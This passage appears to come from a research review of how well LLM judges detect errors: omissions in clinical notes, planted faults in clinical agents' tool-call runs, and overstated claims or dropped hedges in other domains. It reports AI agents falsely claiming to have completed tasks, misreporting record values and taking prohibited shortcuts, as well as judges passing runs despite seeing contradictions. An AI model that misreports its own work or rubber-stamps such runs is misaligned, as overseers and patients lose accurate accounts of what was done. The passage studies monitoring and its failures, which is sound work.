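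The results were worse when the judges assessed one note at a time, as they do in practice. The best design that used scores flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the clean ones, a gap no larger than noise. The two yes-or-no designs that asked about completeness flagged roughly 40% of the notes with omissions, but also about a third of the clean ones. A different threshold would not have helped, since the AUC was between 0.503 and 0.575 for all eight judges.

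Asking about completeness raised both rates here, as it had on MEDEC. It had not improved separation on MEDEC, but these notes really were missing facts, and paired discrimination on omissions improved by 0.04 to 0.08. The instruction therefore helps a little, but it mostly makes the judge flag more.

The added and altered errors came from an earlier version of the benchmark and may have been easier to spot than the omissions. When Fox and colleagues counted only the newly built omissions, the gap between the two groups grew slightly for the best design, from 0.305 to 0.329. They also ran that design on 300 MEDEC texts, whose errors they had not planted. Even without a transcript to consult, it reached a paired discrimination of 0.827 and caught 51.3% of the errors at a 10% false-alarm rate. That discrimination score is below the 0.939 it reached on their own added and altered content, so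 some of those errors were probably easier than MEDEC's, but it is still far above the results for omissions.

Nobody independent has established that clinicians would regard these omissions as documentation failures, and Fox and colleagues call this the main open question about their benchmark's validity.

### Rewording the prompt

The prompt for Composo's own judge told the model that omissions were not errors. Deleting that line didn't help, but adding an instruction to report significant omissions raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6%, with false alarms unchanged at 12.1%. This was the only wording change in the study that caught more omissions with no measured downside, but paired discrimination was still just 0.556. G-Eval, which scores each criterion separately, did about as well, at 0.568.

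Fox and colleagues also used an automatic optimiser called GEPA to rewrite the prompts. GEPA runs a prompt on examples, uses a second model to propose a new version based on the judge's mistakes, and keeps the versions that score better. For the whole-note judge, the selected prompt raised paired discrimination by 7.3 points on the 20 consultations used to select prompts. On 47 consultations that GEPA had never used, the gain was only 0.4 points, well within the change of about six points that could come from rerunning the original judge.

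### Why a missing fact is hard to notice

Fox and colleagues suggest that an omission leaves no text in the note for the judge to point at. If a note mentions a drug that nobody discussed, the judge can search the transcript for the drug's name, but if the note leaves out an allergy, nothing in it prompts the judge to look for one. Asking the judge whether anything is missing doesn't tell it what to look for either.

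*AbsenceBench* (2025), an earlier benchmark outside medicine by Fu and colleagues, gives a model an original document and an edited copy. According to Fox and colleagues, models found inserted text with F1 scores between 86.2% and 99.5%, depending on the kind of document, but their scores fell by an average of 56.9% when text had been deleted. Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to attention, the operation that relates pieces of text to one another, because it can't act on text that isn't there. When they put a placeholder wherever text was missing, models recovered much of the loss. This fix can't help a judge of a clinical note, because placing the marker requires already knowing where the fact is missing.

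The placeholder result is good evidence about comparing two nearly identical documents, but weaker evidence about clinical notes, which never follow the transcript line by line. Fox and colleagues also did not examine attention inside their judge. Their results would also fit the simpler explanation that a model that must answer at once may never go through the transcript fact by fact.

### More reasoning and a second model

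Part of the weakness came from answering without reasoning first. Fox and colleagues gave some prompts a reasoning budget, which lets the model write out intermediate steps before answering, and tested them on 131 omissions from the 47 held-out consultations. With high reasoning effort, the single-call completeness judge's score rose from 0.570 to 0.670. A longer, hand-written prompt with eight worked examples gained almost nothing. Scores on added or altered content also rose, so the gap between the two kinds of error did not close, though that comparison used only 20 pairs.

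They then repeated two of the eight designs with Gemini 3.1 Pro and found the same pattern, with scores of 0.951 and 0.961 on added or altered content against 0.551 and 0.683 on omissions. But on single notes Gemini did much better than GPT-5.4. Its completeness judge detected 19% to 21% of the omissions in each of three runs, with false alarm rates between 0.9% and 3.6%. Google's service doesn't let users switch off reasoning for this model, so the improvement could come from the model or from the small amount of reasoning it did.

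Gemini also gave most clean notes a perfect 10. Flagging every note scored below 10 would have caught 44.9% of the omissions with this one plain question, at a 9.6% false-alarm rate. Fox and colleagues report this only in an appendix and warn that the threshold may not work on other notes, but it still limits what their main result shows. Judges seem worse at omissions in general, but the near-total failure on single notes is specific to GPT-5.4 answering without reasoning.

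### Listing the facts and checking each one

If the difficulty is that the judge has no candidate to look for, supplying candidates should help. Fox and colleagues built a pipeline that does this in five steps:

1. Claude Opus 5 reads the transcript, never the note, and lists the clinically important facts, about 39 per consultation.
2. GPT-5.5 removes facts that are unsupported, duplicated or out of place in a note, and grades the rest by severity. About 38 remain.
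3. GPT-5.4 reads the note with the list and marks each fact as fully present, partly present or absent. It doesn't see the severity grades.
4. GPT-5.5 takes a second look at the facts marked absent. It can restore one only by quoting the words in the note that state it.
5. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is still absent.

On the evaluation set, this caught 24.6% of the omissions and 39.7% of the critical ones, at a 2.7% false-alarm rate. Each flag includes the missing fact, such as the clindamycin allergy, so a clinician can check the note for it without rereading everything.

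The way the last step combines the verdicts matters a good deal. Averaging them into a coverage score works less well because one missing fact among 38 barely changes the average. Clean notes averaged 0.953 and notes with an omission 0.929. On the held-out consultations, the critical-fact rule caught 20.6% of the omissions at a 2.1% false-alarm rate, while a threshold on the average of the same verdicts caught 7.6%. The researchers devised the rule after seeing those verdicts, which could have inflated its results, but it did slightly better on the omissions they had not used, catching 27.8%.

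The second method used a prompt that the optimiser GEPA had produced in an early search. The judge has to list the important facts in the transcript, then look for each one in the note. This prompt scored best in that search, but on notes not used in the search it flagged 23.0% of those with omissions and 21.9% of the clean ones. Every judge in the search had to answer without reasoning, so none had room to write the list. Fox and colleagues later ran the same prompt with high reasoning effort, three times per note, and flagged a note if at least two of its scores were below 10. This evolved prompt caught 36.9% of the omissions, and 58.9% of the critical ones, at a 6.2% false-alarm rate.

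The reported cost per note is $0.046 for the evolved prompt and $0.45 for the pipeline. The lower figure covers a single call, but the majority rule needs three, which brings the cost to about $0.14. The pipeline also becomes cheaper per note when several notes come from one consultation, because it lists the facts only once.

The normal-curve formula gives a rough idea of how these operating points compare:

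| Judge | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best scored design of the eight, GPT-5.4 | 8.3% | 6.5% | 0.1 |
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 1.2 |
| Evolved prompt, GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% | 1.2 |
| Plain completeness question, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.9% | 9.6% | 1.2 |

The false-alarm rates for the two methods are based on three and seven clean notes, and the researchers found all three lower thresholds after seeing some of the scores. As far as these limited data show, the methods separate flawed from clean notes about equally well and differ mainly in how readily they flag a note. Gemini separates the notes about as well when asked a plain question, which complicates the claim that listing the facts is what restores detection.

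### How much the list itself contributes

On pairs, the pipeline has a clearer advantage. A shorter version without the severity grades or the second look scored 0.786 on the held-out omissions, against 0.531 to 0.649 for the best of the eight designs over three runs. With Gemini as the checker, the two versions of the pipeline scored 0.798 and 0.824, while asking Gemini the plain question gave 0.668. On single notes, however, at a 2.1% false-alarm rate, the pipeline's detection rate was only 5.6 points higher than that question's (22.1% against 16.5%).

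Fox and colleagues separated the effect of the list from that of the individual verdicts by putting the pipeline's list into an ordinary prompt that still asked for one overall score. Paired discrimination rose from 0.570 to 0.634, about a third of the way to the pipeline's 0.786. Adding high reasoning effort raised it to 0.699. The rest of the gain seems to come from requiring a verdict on each fact. An overall score loses that detail, and even with the list in its prompt, the judge gave only four different scores across 198 notes.

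The evidence for the evolved prompt is weaker. With the same reasoning effort, it scored 0.669 on the held-out pairs and the plain completeness question scored 0.670, so the instruction to list the facts did not improve the ranking of pairs. The instruction may have made the judge give clean notes a consistent 10, which makes a simple threshold possible. Nobody has tested whether GPT-5.4 would also give clean notes a consistent 10 with the plain question.

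A more basic objection is that the pipeline resembles the way the researchers built the benchmark. Both use Claude Opus 5 to list facts from the transcript, so the pipeline might just be looking for the facts that its own model tends to select. Fox and colleagues answer this with a cruder recipe, in which GPT-5.4 uses different prompts to extract about 62 facts per consultation and check the note for each one. Under its natural rule, this recipe flagged 98.7% of clean notes, since no real note contains all those facts. But its coverage score reached 0.801 on the held-out pairs, so the gain evidently doesn't depend on one model's list.

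They also report a test in which Fox, a physician and the study's lead author, read ten notes on which the pipeline and the best of the eight designs disagreed, without knowing which judge had given which verdict. Fox agreed with the pipeline all ten times, but this is limited evidence because Fox was not an independent reader and the sample contained only disagreements. Fox's severity grades were less favourable to the pipeline. In a blind reading of ten facts that had triggered a flag, Fox rated one as critical. After seeing the model's reasons, Fox rated six as critical and considered all ten clinically relevant.

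### Errors that the new methods miss

A judge that only checks whether facts are present does not test for invented ones. The pipeline's coverage score reached only 0.661 on added or altered content, lower than any of the eight simple designs. A pipeline of this kind therefore needs a second judge to check that the transcript supports the note. The evolved prompt checks for both missing facts and unsupported content, and it scored 0.978.

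Both methods fail when a restatement of the removed fact remains in the note. Of the 57 notes where this happened, the pipeline flagged none and the evolved prompt flagged four, which is about its false-alarm rate. Without these notes, the pipeline would detect 30.5% of omissions and the evolved prompt 44.1%.

It is debatable whether the pipeline should have flagged these notes, since they still contain the fact. Fox and colleagues argue that it should have, because in 55 of the 61 such pairs in the whole benchmark the surviving statement is under a different heading, so a doctor who looks only at the examination section would miss the finding. In 37 of the 61, however, the fact survives in the assessment or plan, where someone reading the whole note would come across it. The pipeline's instructions count a fact as present wherever it appears in the note, so the pipeline could hardly have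 flagged these notes. Checking each section separately might catch them, but the researchers haven't tried it.

### Physicians and other completeness judges

People miss many omissions too. Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients and had primary-care physicians review them. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions, similar to the LLM judges, and about the same share of the objective errors. The LLM judges, however, were worse at catching omissions than other errors.

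The comparison is loose because the physicians read short messages without a source document, and Fox and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for them. People can do better when they have the source document. In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, clinicians who had it found 50.4% of omissions. That study is the fairer comparison for a judge that has the transcript, and the best method for GPT-5.4 still finds a smaller share of omissions than those clinicians did.

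Independent work on LLM judges mostly agrees with the main finding. Fox and colleagues report that in *Same verdict, different reasons* (DeLucia and colleagues, 2026), judges assessing whether medical chatbots' answers were complete had an AUC at or slightly above chance, and that better rubrics and prompts mostly shifted the threshold. That study had no added or altered errors for comparison, so it supports the finding that completeness is hard to judge, but not that omissions are harder to detect than other errors. Dahlberg and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for that difference. They edited clinical notes in three languages, and their judge reacted about half as strongly to deletions as to modifications. Hussain and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in a study of mental-health chatbots, but they used F1, which depends on how common each kind of error is.

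### Notes from three commercial scribes

Finally, Fox and colleagues tested the judges on 261 notes from three commercial scribes. A panel of models had confirmed at least one omission in 87 of these notes and had found no error in the other 174. Each judge kept its threshold from the benchmark, but the evolved prompt ran only once per note.

| Judge | Flagged, of 87 notes with a confirmed omission | Flagged, of 174 notes with no confirmed error |
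|---|---|---|
| Best scored design of the eight | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Pipeline | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Evolved prompt | 85.1% | 44.2% |

Detection rose for all three judges, but false alarms rose too, about eightfold for the pipeline and sevenfold for the evolved prompt. Some of the flags in the last column are probably correct, because the real notes were less complete than the benchmark's. The pipeline found an average of 2.0 missing facts per real note, against 1.1 on the benchmark. How many flags are correct depends on what counts as worth reporting. In a related analysis of the scribes' notes, the share with something worth reporting ranged from 27.8% to 96.5%, depending on the instructions given to the reviewing models.

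The pipeline also lost most of its advantage. By the normal-curve formula, d′ was about 0.8 for both the pipeline and the simple design, which had barely separated the benchmark's notes. This is probably because the 87 notes contained 284 confirmed errors of all kinds, an average of more than three per note. A judge that misses omissions can still flag such a note for an invented finding. Planted pairs with one error each show what a judge can detect, but they don't reliably predict how often it will flag real notes.

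When the pipeline flagged a note, it usually named the right problem. It flagged 45 of the 87 notes, and in 34 of those 45, a fact it named matched an omission the panel had confirmed, based on overlap in wording.

With its threshold lowered to flag only scores below 8, the evolved prompt had a detection rate of 32.2% and a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. A hospital would need a set of its own notes, checked for completeness, to choose that threshold. It would probably need a separate set for each scribe product, because the original threshold produced false-alarm rates from 30% to 71% across the three. Fox and colleagues did not adjust the pipeline's rule this way, so no setting has been shown to keep its false-alarm rate on real notes below their own limit of 10%.

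## Planted faults in the actions of clinical agents

A clinical agent is a language model that can search a patient's record, enter results and place orders through tool calls, which are structured requests to other software. Checking its work means checking a run, which consists of the log of those calls, the record system's responses, any reasoning the agent wrote and its final answer. A run can contain a serious fault even if the final answer reads well.

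Ghafouri took runs verified as correct from MedAgentBench, a simulated health-record system with tasks written by clinicians, and made 416 copies with one planted fault each and 60 copies with a harmless edit. Six open-weight judges then returned 32,112 verdicts on the runs under different conditions.

The planted faults were of eight types. The agent could act on the wrong patient, order the wrong dose, swap a unit, use the wrong clinical code or ignore a result it had retrieved. It could also skip a required laboratory check, report a value that the record contradicted, or claim to have completed something it never submitted.

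### Faults that no judge can detect

Ghafouri gave the judges four views of a run. The narrowest contained only the final answer. The next added the tool calls, so a judge could see what the agent had looked up and ordered. The third added the record system's responses, and the fullest also included the agent's reasoning.

Many faults don't change the final answer. An agent that skips a laboratory check can still report, truthfully, that it placed the order. A judge that sees only the answer then receives exactly the same prompt for the faulty run as for its clean twin. Its verdict may vary between readings, but the probability of each verdict depends only on the prompt. If V is what the judge sees, then

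V(faulty run) = V(clean twin) implies P(flag | faulty run) = P(flag | clean twin)

The expected flag-rate difference on such faults is therefore zero, however capable the judge is. Mohammadi, whose method Ghafouri builds on, notes that this doesn't apply to a judge that can look things up.

In Mohammadi's simulated customer-support desk, for example, an agent must check that an order is eligible before refunding it. Four of the six planted fault types left the agent's reply unchanged. A judge with 14 billion parameters, which saw only the customer's request and the reply, flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type. It flagged the matching versions without the fault at the same rates. The rates varied because some fault types occurred mostly in situations where the judge tended to flag any reply. When Mohammadi reran the prompt two months later on newer software for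 running the model, the judge flagged only 20% to 26% of the faults, and it still flagged the versions without them equally often.

Ghafouri's judges behaved in the same way. When they saw only the answer, their flag-rate difference was −0.01 on faults that left the answer unchanged. The expected value was known in advance, so this result mostly confirms that the experiment worked. The judges also flagged 56% of the correct runs.

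Showing judges the tool calls helped, and also showing them the record's responses raised the flag-rate difference by a further 0.39. With the full view, the difference reached 0.75 across all faults and about 0.8 for faults that left the answer unchanged, with false-alarm rates of 6% to 8%.

A judge can also be shown a faulty value and still be unable to check it. A misreported value appears in the final answer, so even the narrowest view of the run includes it, but without the record's responses the judge has nothing to compare it with. Adding the responses raised the difference in flag rate between runs with these faults and their clean twins by 0.64. Ghafouri's other figures imply that the difference had been close to zero before.

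The instructions mattered less, and changing them with the view held constant moved the flag-rate difference by at most 0.10. Mohammadi found a larger effect. When the judge saw every step and had to check each one, it flagged every fault that left the reply unchanged and none of the clean twins, a flag-rate difference of 1.00. When the same model saw every step but had to judge only the reply, the difference fell to 0.69. It still caught every refund that the agent made without the eligibility check or for the wrong amount, but it flagged only 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent had looked up the order twice and never read the refund policy.

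### The effect of showing the agent's reasoning

Ghafouri found no overall improvement when judges saw the agent's reasoning, even though it can show why the agent took a step. For misreported values, seeing the reasoning lowered detection by 0.18. The experiment doesn't establish why.

One is that fluent reasoning persuades the judge. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had ten models judge answers to factual questions, with and without the reasoning behind each answer. Qwen3-8B wrote one set of answers, and about three quarters of them were wrong. When the same model judged that set, it accepted about 50% of the wrong answers without the reasoning and 86% with it. For Qwen3-32B, the rate rose from 75% to 80%. Both models were also among Ghafouri's judges.

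Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, accepted fewer wrong answers when given the reasoning (8%, down from 29% without it), but it also rejected many more of the correct ones. The reasoning's persuasive effect therefore seems to depend on the judge. The comparison with Ghafouri's study is also loose, because the judges of factual answers had no source to consult, while Ghafouri's judges had the record's responses in the same prompt.

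A simpler explanation is that the reasoning makes the log longer, while the judge still has to match one number in the answer with one line of the record. The reasoning may also repeat the false value, which could make that value look better supported. Both explanations are conjectures.

Some judges noticed the contradiction and passed the run anyway. Ghafouri reviewed 40 "safe" verdicts and found nine in which the judge's explanation acknowledged that the reported value contradicted the record. Mohammadi found something similar when an agent followed every step correctly but added an invented claim to its reply, such as having cancelled a subscription that no step mentioned. The judge that checked every step missed 41 of these 50 faults, and in 11 of the 41 its explanation mentioned the invented claim and accepted it. For such cases, the judge's prompt may need to state that a false report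 counts as a fault even when the agent's actions were correct.

However, hiding the reasoning isn't a safe general rule. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, asked GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 to find the faulty step in runs of an agent that plays a text game. The three models found it in 56% to 59% of runs, and removing the agent's reasoning lowered their accuracy by 42 to 46 percentage points. In many of these runs, the error showed in the reasoning. In one, the agent declared a book ready to be placed before it had found one. This suggests that the reasoning helps judges when it contains the fault but may distract or mislead them when the evidence is in the record.

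### Misses by type of fault

The table shows the share of faults each method caught, with the judges using the full view. The grader is MedAgentBench's own scoring program, which uses reference answers. The checker is a program Ghafouri wrote that applies fixed rules to the run and the full patient record.

| Planted fault | Number | Grader | Rule checker | Average judge | Majority of six judges |
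|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Wrong size of dose | 18 | 100% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Swapped unit | 60 | 100% | 30% | 99% | 100% |
| Ignored result | 60 | 100% | 100% | 78% | 85% |
| Skipped laboratory check | 38 | 0% | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Misreported value | 60 | 100% | 70% | 49% | 35% |
| False completion | 60 | 100% | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong code | 60 | 100% | 0% | 95% | 100% |
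| All faults | 416 | 91% | 71% | 84% | 87% |

The judges were best at detecting wrong patients, doses, units and codes, with flag-rate differences between 0.83 and 0.93. They generally caught wrong values more easily than missing actions, the opposite of what Ghafouri had predicted. This fits the finding that judges are weak at detecting facts missing from clinical notes.

The judges caught 95% of skipped laboratory checks, but this overstates how well they detect this fault, because they also flagged at least a fifth of the clean twins, where the agent had done the check. The flag-rate difference was therefore at most 0.74. The judges caught only 49% of misreported values, but they seldom flagged the clean twins, so the flag-rate difference was 0.45.

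### Differences between the judges

The six judges had quite different operating points with the full view:

| Judge | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Flag-rate difference | d′ (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 89% | 5% | 0.81 | 2.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 3% | 0.81 | 2.9 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 96% | 14% | 0.77 | 2.8 |
| MedGemma 27B | 78% | 3% | 0.73 | 2.7 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 71% | 1% | 0.69 | 2.9 |
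| Qwen3 8B | 87% | 13% | 0.67 | 2.3 |

The flag-rate difference is slightly smaller than the gap between the first two columns, probably because a clean twin shared by several faults counts more than once.

Ghafouri reports that larger models did better within both the Qwen3 and gpt-oss families. By the normal-curve formula, the two gpt-oss models have about the same d′, which suggests that the gap between them comes mostly from how readily each model calls a run unsafe. However, that estimate is sensitive to rounding because the smaller model's false-alarm rate is so low. The larger model has a higher AUC based on the judges' stated confidence, at 0.93 against 0.81. But the prompt asked for the probability that the run was unsafe, and many judges gave a high number alongside a "safe" verdict, so Ghafouri had to realign the scores with the verdicts.

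These results are much better than those open models achieved on altered clinical notes. One likely reason is that the record usually shows whether an action was wrong, while the correct diagnosis in a note can be a matter of judgement. Even so, Ghafouri calculates that only 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct if 1% of runs contained a fault, and 63% if 5% did. At the rates in the table, roughly 40% of gpt-oss 20B's warnings would be correct if 1% of runs contained a fault, but it would miss nearly 30% of faults.

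### The most dangerous faults

Ghafouri graded each fault's potential harm on a four-level scale using fixed rules, and no clinicians reviewed the grades. Only 12 faults reached the highest level, and nine of these were tenfold overdoses. Five judges caught all 12. MedGemma 27B, the only judge with medical training, missed four of the 12, all of them overdoses, which is a miss rate of 33% (95% confidence interval 8% to 67%).

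Across all faults, MedGemma's flag-rate difference was 0.08 lower than that of its general-purpose counterpart, Gemma 3 27B, although MedGemma had done better on altered notes. In both studies, MedGemma flagged fewer of the flawed texts than Gemma 3. Its lower flag rate helped on the notes, but here both models had the same false-alarm rate, 3%.

The flag-rate difference was 0.16 higher for the most harmful faults than for the rest. The most harmful faults were mostly dose errors, which the judges caught well anyway, so this doesn't show that potential harm itself improved detection. In the two highest harm levels together, a majority of the judges missed 18 faults, all of them misreported values. A clinician who acts on a wrong laboratory value could harm the patient even if the agent's own orders were correct.

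### Combining judges with a rule checker

The grader caught every fault of seven types but passed all 38 runs with a skipped laboratory check. It also needs reference answers, which don't exist for a real patient. The rule checker and the judges work without reference answers and together caught 97% of the faults.

The checker and the judges work well together because they miss different faults. The checker can confirm that the agent retrieved a laboratory result before placing an order, but it caught none of the wrong codes and only 30% of the swapped units. A majority of the judges caught every fault of both types. For each fault type except misreported values, either the checker alone or the majority alone caught every fault. The faults that both missed, about 12, must therefore be misreported values, about a fifth of that type.

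Adding more judges helped much less. A majority vote of all six raised the flag-rate difference only from 0.81, the best single score, to about 0.85, because the judges' errors largely overlapped. A majority vote misses a fault when most judges miss it, and on misreported values it caught 35%, compared with 49% for the average judge.

A rule checker also has drawbacks. Adding one to the judges and flagging every run that either flags can't reduce false alarms. A rule that works on scripted test runs may also fail on real ones. Mohammadi's checker originally had no rule about the order of tool calls, and it missed all 50 runs in which the agent used the wrong tool. A new rule requiring the standard sequence caught all 50 with no false alarms on the scripted clean runs. But when a real model drove the agent, the rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the original checker had passed.

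### Planted faults and agents' own mistakes

A planted fault may be easier to catch than a natural one if planting it leaves a trace. Xu and Gao found that in 310 of their 311 text-game runs, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the faulty step because of how the benchmark's makers had inserted the error. Choosing the last step with any reasoning therefore identified the faulty step with 99.7% accuracy.

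Judges trained on these runs learned to rely on this pattern. They scored almost perfectly, then lost 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao filled in reasoning after the fault. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, lost at most nine points. Ghafouri's judges weren't trained on planted faults either, and the 60 harmless edits had little effect on their verdicts. Traces of editing therefore probably don't explain the main results, though some kinds of fault may leave different traces from those of a harmless edit.

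Natural faults can also take forms that planted faults do not. Mohammadi ran an agent on 60 support cases, and the checker or the final outcome showed a fault in 13. In all 13, the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged 6 of these, compared with 44 of the 50 planted early stops. In the seven it missed, the agent looked up the order and then wrote a reply that sounded like a resolution, a pattern the planting program never produced.

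Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, found the same weakness on a larger scale. In simulated airline, retail and telecom support, agents often claimed to have completed a task when the database showed otherwise. None of five judge models distinguished these runs from real successes with an AUC above 0.65 under any prompt, even one that included the full task specification. Ghafouri's judges, by contrast, caught 80% of planted false completions. Planted false completions may be easier to catch because the claimed action is missing from the log, whereas an agent that fails on its own may have taken some action and got it wrong.

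Advani traces part of the failure to the agents' confident closing messages. Judges rated runs with such messages as more complete than runs in which the agent reported failure, regardless of what the agent had done. Removing the closing message improved the AUC for four of the five judges, but only slightly, with the best rising from 0.576 to 0.640. This offers some evidence that an agent's own words can influence a judge's ratings, but also suggests that hiding them won't solve the problem.

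### How often a passing run contains a fault

Ghafouri also examined 1,260 unmodified runs by two agents, gpt-oss 120B and Qwen3 32B. The grader passed 587 of them, and the rule checker flagged nine of those, or 1.5%. In all nine, the agent was right to place no order but had never retrieved the laboratory result that would justify the decision. Seven of the nine came from Qwen3 32B. The checker cannot detect wrong codes and misses many unit errors, so the runs it passed may contain other problems, though the grader should catch most of those.

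Other studies found hidden faults far more often. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) had GPT-5 judge successful customer-service runs by three agents. It marked between 27% and 78% of them as breaking at least one requirement, depending on the agent and task domain. False alarms by the judge could account for part of this. If six independent checks each wrongly failed 5% of clean runs, about 26% of clean runs would fail at least one. Cao and colleagues also examined 131 cases by hand and found that some of the problems came from the benchmark, including contradictory rules for scoring success.

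In a closer comparison, *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on auditing real, de-identified hospital records. The systems reached the right verdict in 65.3% to 76.1% of cases. Accuracy was 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points lower when correct verdicts counted only if the system hadn't used a prohibited shortcut. For the worst-affected system, about one in five correct verdicts involved such a shortcut.

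The tasks in these audits required agents to search long records and reconcile conflicting sources, while Ghafouri's tasks were short. Longer tasks leave more room for an agent to reach the right answer by a bad route, so the 1.5% may not apply to them. In the planted part of Ghafouri's study, the medication runs were scripted, not produced by an agent, although the flag-rate difference on the original MedAgentBench tasks alone was 0.72, close to the overall 0.75. Each faulty run also had only one fault. *PhysicianBench* (2026) would allow a harder test, because its tasks are long and based on real consultations, and it checks each action against the resulting state of the record.

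## Planted and natural edits outside medicine: stronger claims, lost hedges and outdated rules

A text can mislead even when every fact in it is in place. A claim can cover more cases than the evidence does, a summary can drop the word "may", or an answer can correctly quote a rule that has since been replaced. Three studies from 2026 tested judges on such errors outside medicine. In all three, the judge had the source or both versions of the text. Without the source, a better model would probably not have helped much. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compared three judges with and without the source, and the more capable judges did not close the gap between the two conditions.

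### Broader claims and firmer claims

In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with English scientific sentences that matched their evidence and made one small edit to each. A scope edit widens what the claim covers, as when "some" becomes "all". A strength edit makes the claim firmer without changing what it covers, as when "may reduce noise" becomes "reduces noise". A control edit changes only the formatting, the tone or the order of the clauses.

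Three people then read each pair without knowing which sentence had been edited, and marked whether either claimed more than the evidence allowed. A majority confirmed 116 of the 144 scope edits and 130 of the 144 strength edits, and only those edits counted. Human readers therefore had no more trouble spotting strength edits than scope edits.

Seven judges graded the sentences. Chen and colleagues set each judge's threshold so that at most 10% of the control edits changed its verdict, then counted how often the other edits changed the verdict.

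| Edit | Kind | Confirmed edits | Verdict changed (average of seven judges) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier | Scope | 31 | 44.5% |
| Extension to a neighbouring field | Scope | 25 | 44.5% |
| One observation restated as a general property | Scope | 26 | 35.8% |
| Wider population | Scope | 34 | 29.9% |
| Condition removed | Strength | 33 | 37.9% |
| Intensifier added | Strength | 49 | 23.5% |
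| Hedge removed | Strength | 48 | 21.0% |
| Format, tone or clause order | Control | 96 | 5.5% |

Overall, scope edits changed the verdict 38.3% of the time and strength edits 26.2%. These rates depend on the strict threshold, and a looser one would have raised them. The 12-point gap is more informative because the same threshold applied to both kinds of edit. All seven judges changed their verdicts more often for scope edits, though for one the difference was only 0.3 points. The 95% interval for the average gap is 5 to 19 points.

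The judges were all lighter, cheaper models, and nobody has run the test on the leading ones. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict on 63% of scope edits and 50% of strength edits, while Llama 4 Scout did so on about 9% of each. Haiku gave a sentence the same grade on a second reading only 41% of the time, so some of its changed verdicts may be noise, although it changed its verdict on only 8% of control edits.

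Fox and colleagues suggested that judges overlook missing facts because an omission leaves no text to point at. This explanation fits removed hedges but not the other strength edits as well. Adding "substantially" puts a new word in the sentence, yet the judges reacted to it almost as rarely as to a removed hedge. Removing a condition is a deletion, yet they reacted to it more often than to two of the four scope edits, possibly because it shortened the sentence most or because a claim without its condition also covers more situations. If removed conditions counted as scope edits, the gap would grow from 12 to about 16 points.

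The paper's abstract also claims that an instruction to be accurate pushes scope and strength in opposite directions. Chen and colleagues had not tested this, so it is only a prediction.

*Relevant Is Not Warranted* (2026) introduces ForceBench, a similar test for citations. It keeps the cited passage fixed while making the claim more certain, broader or more precise, so a sound judge should find the claim less well supported. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, cite this paper as evidence that judges accept claims the cited passage does not justify.

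### Tests that leave out the errors models cannot see

Researchers who plant errors have to check that each edit did what they intended, and using a model is the cheapest way. Chen and colleagues used a model that was not among the seven judges to confirm that the edits left the facts and style unchanged. They also recorded whether the model classed each edit as widening the claim, which it did for 24.1% of 957 scope edits and 8.8% of 794 strength edits.

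These figures agree with the judges' results but are weaker evidence. No human had confirmed that these edits changed the claim, and the model compared two sentences side by side instead of grading them. The prompt's wording may also have widened the difference, because it asked whether the second sentence's scope was broader, narrower or the same, and "the same" is arguably the right answer when only a hedge has been removed.

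In an earlier version of the procedure, an edit entered the test only if the checking model confirmed that it had widened the claim. The model rejected all 12 verified strength edits it checked. Each rejection included a note that the sentence had changed but that the change did not matter.

A filter like this inflates judges' measured detection rates. Suppose a model detects 9 of 100 strength edits and a judge detects the same 9. The judge's detection rate is 9% on the full set but would be 100% on a test that kept only the edits the model had detected. Two real models would overlap less, so the inflation would be smaller, but it would persist as long as they tended to miss the same edits.

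MedRECT's difficulty filter was of this kind, because it dropped every clinical note that no model got fully right. It also dropped the easiest notes, so its net effect on scores is hard to predict.

In the final version, Chen and colleagues had human annotators decide whether an edit had strengthened the claim. Part of their description still requires the checking model to name the type of edit correctly, which would bring back some of the filter. They probably didn't enforce this as written, because 51 added intensifiers reached the annotators even though intensifiers weren't on the model's list of types.

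### Hearsay stored as fact

Kwon (2026), in *FACTWASH*, studied errors that models made on their own. Many AI assistants have a memory made up of short entries, which a model writes by condensing conversations and the assistant can consult later. In one test, the conversation contained the sentence "Rumor has it Alice now has admin access after the reorg". The stored entry dropped the hedge and added a date, stating as fact that Alice had become an administrator around late July or early August 2026.

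FACTWASH is a program that checks entries against their sources, mainly with word lists. For example, it flags an entry if the source contains a hedge and the entry does not. Kwon compared it with a direct LLM judge, which read the source and the entry and decided whether the entry would mislead someone who read it later. A human labeller had answered the same question and flagged 20 of 44 entries from real output.

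| Checker | Flagged, of the 20 misleading entries | Flagged, of the other 24 (derived) |
|---|---|---|
| FACTWASH word lists | 19 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 | 0 |

Haiku missed 14 of the 20 and Sonnet, the larger model, missed 10. The explanations for these misses included phrases such as "accurately captures the core fact" and "preserves the key information". The judge seems to have checked whether the main claim survived and passed the entry if it did. A model's explanation doesn't always reflect how it reached its verdict, but these explanations fit the results.

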